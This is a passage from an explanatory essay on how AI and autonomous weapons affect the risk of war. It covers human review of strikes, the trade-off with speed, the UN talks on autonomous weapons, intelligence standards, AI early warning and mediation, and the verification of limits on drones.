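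An operator also needs the authority to refuse. An officer with good evidence and plenty of time may still approve a strike because his commander has promised a certain number of targets by morning. Hering lost his career after asking an awkward question, which would discourage a young officer from doing the same.

To make a meaningful decision, a person needs enough time to examine the case, evidence that did not come through the system, some knowledge of how the system fails, and the freedom to say no without punishment. It also matters what happens if the person does nothing. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is confused or distracted has in effect approved the shot.

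Armed forces could measure whether these conditions exist. Suppose a commander secretly adds 20 false targets to the 1,000 real ones that reviewers check in an exercise. If the reviewers approve 18 of the 20, they are catching one error in ten. The commander could then test whether more time or a second source of information helps them more.

### The cost of delay

Commanders reply that delay also kills people. If 20 missiles approach a ship within a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, he can approve only six. Jaura mentions other benefits of autonomy. A drone that can finish its mission after the enemy jams its radio doesn't need a pilot near the front, and one that can call off an attack when civilians appear may be safer than an artillery shell. He argues that the fair comparison is between real systems under real conditions, including frightened and angry soldiers.

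The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy takes the military argument much further, directing the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't do quite what people want. In September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI.

The argument from speed is very strong for a ship under attack but weak for a building on a target list. The compound beside the school in Minab could not move, and the United States chose the day the war began, so it could have checked the list first. Moving targets are harder. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, a ten-minute check could lead to hundreds of deaths, but if the suspected launcher is a water tanker, the check could save the driver. A sensible rule would allow less time for checking when delay would do more harm, and would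 require someone to show that the delay would in fact be harmful.

People can also make the decision earlier. A captain who has no time to approve each interception can still decide to switch on the ship's defences for one hour, in an area where no airliners fly, against objects above a certain speed. But he needs to know how the system will behave within those limits.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

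Countries have discussed such limits for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

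Members at the UN talks on autonomous weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine's position suggests that a country can depend heavily on drones in a war and still be willing to discuss limits.

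InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and got a treaty in 1997, though without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty's later history supports the human-causes view. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine. Their reason was fear that Russia might attack them too, rather than any change in the mines.

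Even a binding treaty might do little to prevent wars from starting, because the Geneva talks are mainly about protecting civilians. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on weapons that target people would still let two navies send autonomous boats against each other's ships, which is a more likely way for a flash war to start. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would help more, if governments could agree on a test for predictability.

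American rules are looser than the Red Cross's proposals. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some weapons that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November, according to Frudd.

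### Standards for AI-assisted intelligence

Intelligence standards address misperception, and they may be the easiest of these measures to introduce because a government can adopt them without its rival's consent. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo shows why they are needed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for them to see the source.

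The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study funded by the Future of Life Institute, recommends safeguards for high-risk uses such as military decision support, including independent review, stricter approval for riskier uses, tests of how people work with the system, and audit logs of what the system did and who relied on it. Under such rules, an analyst could use a chatbot to summarise shipping news without approval, but a second analyst, working from the original documents, would have to check any claim that might lead to armed men boarding a foreign ship.

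Labelling reports that AI helped to write would be useful, but a label soon loses its value if nearly every report has one. Marking individual claims would be more informative. If an officer reads that a person has seen the manifest but only the chatbot identified the cargo as nuclear parts, the officer knows what to check.

### AI for early warning and mediation

AI might also help prevent wars. In United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance*, rector Tshilidzi Marwala argues that wars have many interacting causes, which older statistical models oversimplify. For example, trade may calm one rivalry and worsen another. He hopes AI can find such patterns, identify pairs of countries at risk of war, and help diplomats compare possible responses. He would require that officials can understand and question the forecasts, that someone is accountable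 for the data and assumptions, that the system does not replace political judgement, and that its makers keep checking it as the world changes.

Wars are rare, so even a good warning system would give mostly false alarms. Suppose a program monitors 200 pairs of rival countries, one of which will go to war this year. It has a 90% chance of flagging that pair, but it also flags 5% of the peaceful pairs, or about ten, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct.

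Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how governments respond. If they send a mediator each time, eleven wasted trips are worth making for a chance to prevent a war. But the program could cause the wars it predicts if countries mobilise their armies at every alarm. Success would also be hard to recognise, because when a mediator prevents a war, the alarm looks false.

Software could also help during negotiations. In the earlier example of a disputed territory, A would accept anything above 0.5 and B would concede up to 0.75, but neither knew the other's limit. Each could secretly give its limit to a program that both trust. If the acceptable ranges overlap, as they do here, the program outputs the midpoint, 0.625. Otherwise, it reports only that there is no deal.

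Both sides have a reason to lie. If A claims to need 0.7, the midpoint rises to 0.725. If B also claims it can concede at most 0.6, the program finds no overlap and wrongly reports that no deal is possible. The program protects each side's secrets, but it doesn't remove the incentive to bluff that Fearon described, and it can't make either side keep its promise later.

### Where the two views agree and conflict

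Several of these measures make sense on either view, though for different reasons.

| Measure | Why the human-causes view supports it | Why the escalation view supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channels | Rivals can correct a misunderstanding | A government can explain that nobody ordered an attack |
| More time to check warnings | Leaders decide badly in a hurry | People can find a machine's error before acting on it |
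| Standards for AI-assisted intelligence | False beliefs can lead to war | Software can make a false belief look well founded |
| Checks on a leader's power to start a war | Leaders have to consider costs that fall on others | They slow a deliberate response, but not an automatic one |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Support is weaker, because rivals may find other weapons | Fewer machines can react to one another |

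People disagree most about the last row. Those who think rivalry is the real danger can point to the countries that left the mine treaty, but those who fear a flash war will not want to wait for the rivalry to end. In Shenzhen, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

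Limits on autonomous drones would also be harder to verify than limits on hypersonic missiles. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone may become autonomous overnight through a software update. A drone without an antenna probably has no pilot, as investigators inferred in Zaporizhzhia, but an antenna doesn't prove that a pilot is in charge. A government that obeyed a ban might therefore fear that its rival was cheating, which would add a new commitment problem to the old ones.

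Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which required their ships to keep clear of one another and not to simulate attacks. It did not limit the size of either navy. A similar agreement could require armed drones to stay a set distance from the other side's ships and warning radars, and forbid them to fire in response to jamming. Each side could see the other's drones on radar and complain when one came too close. The agreement would reduce the chance that machines start shooting at each other, but it would leave both governments with all their weapons and reasons to distrust each other.
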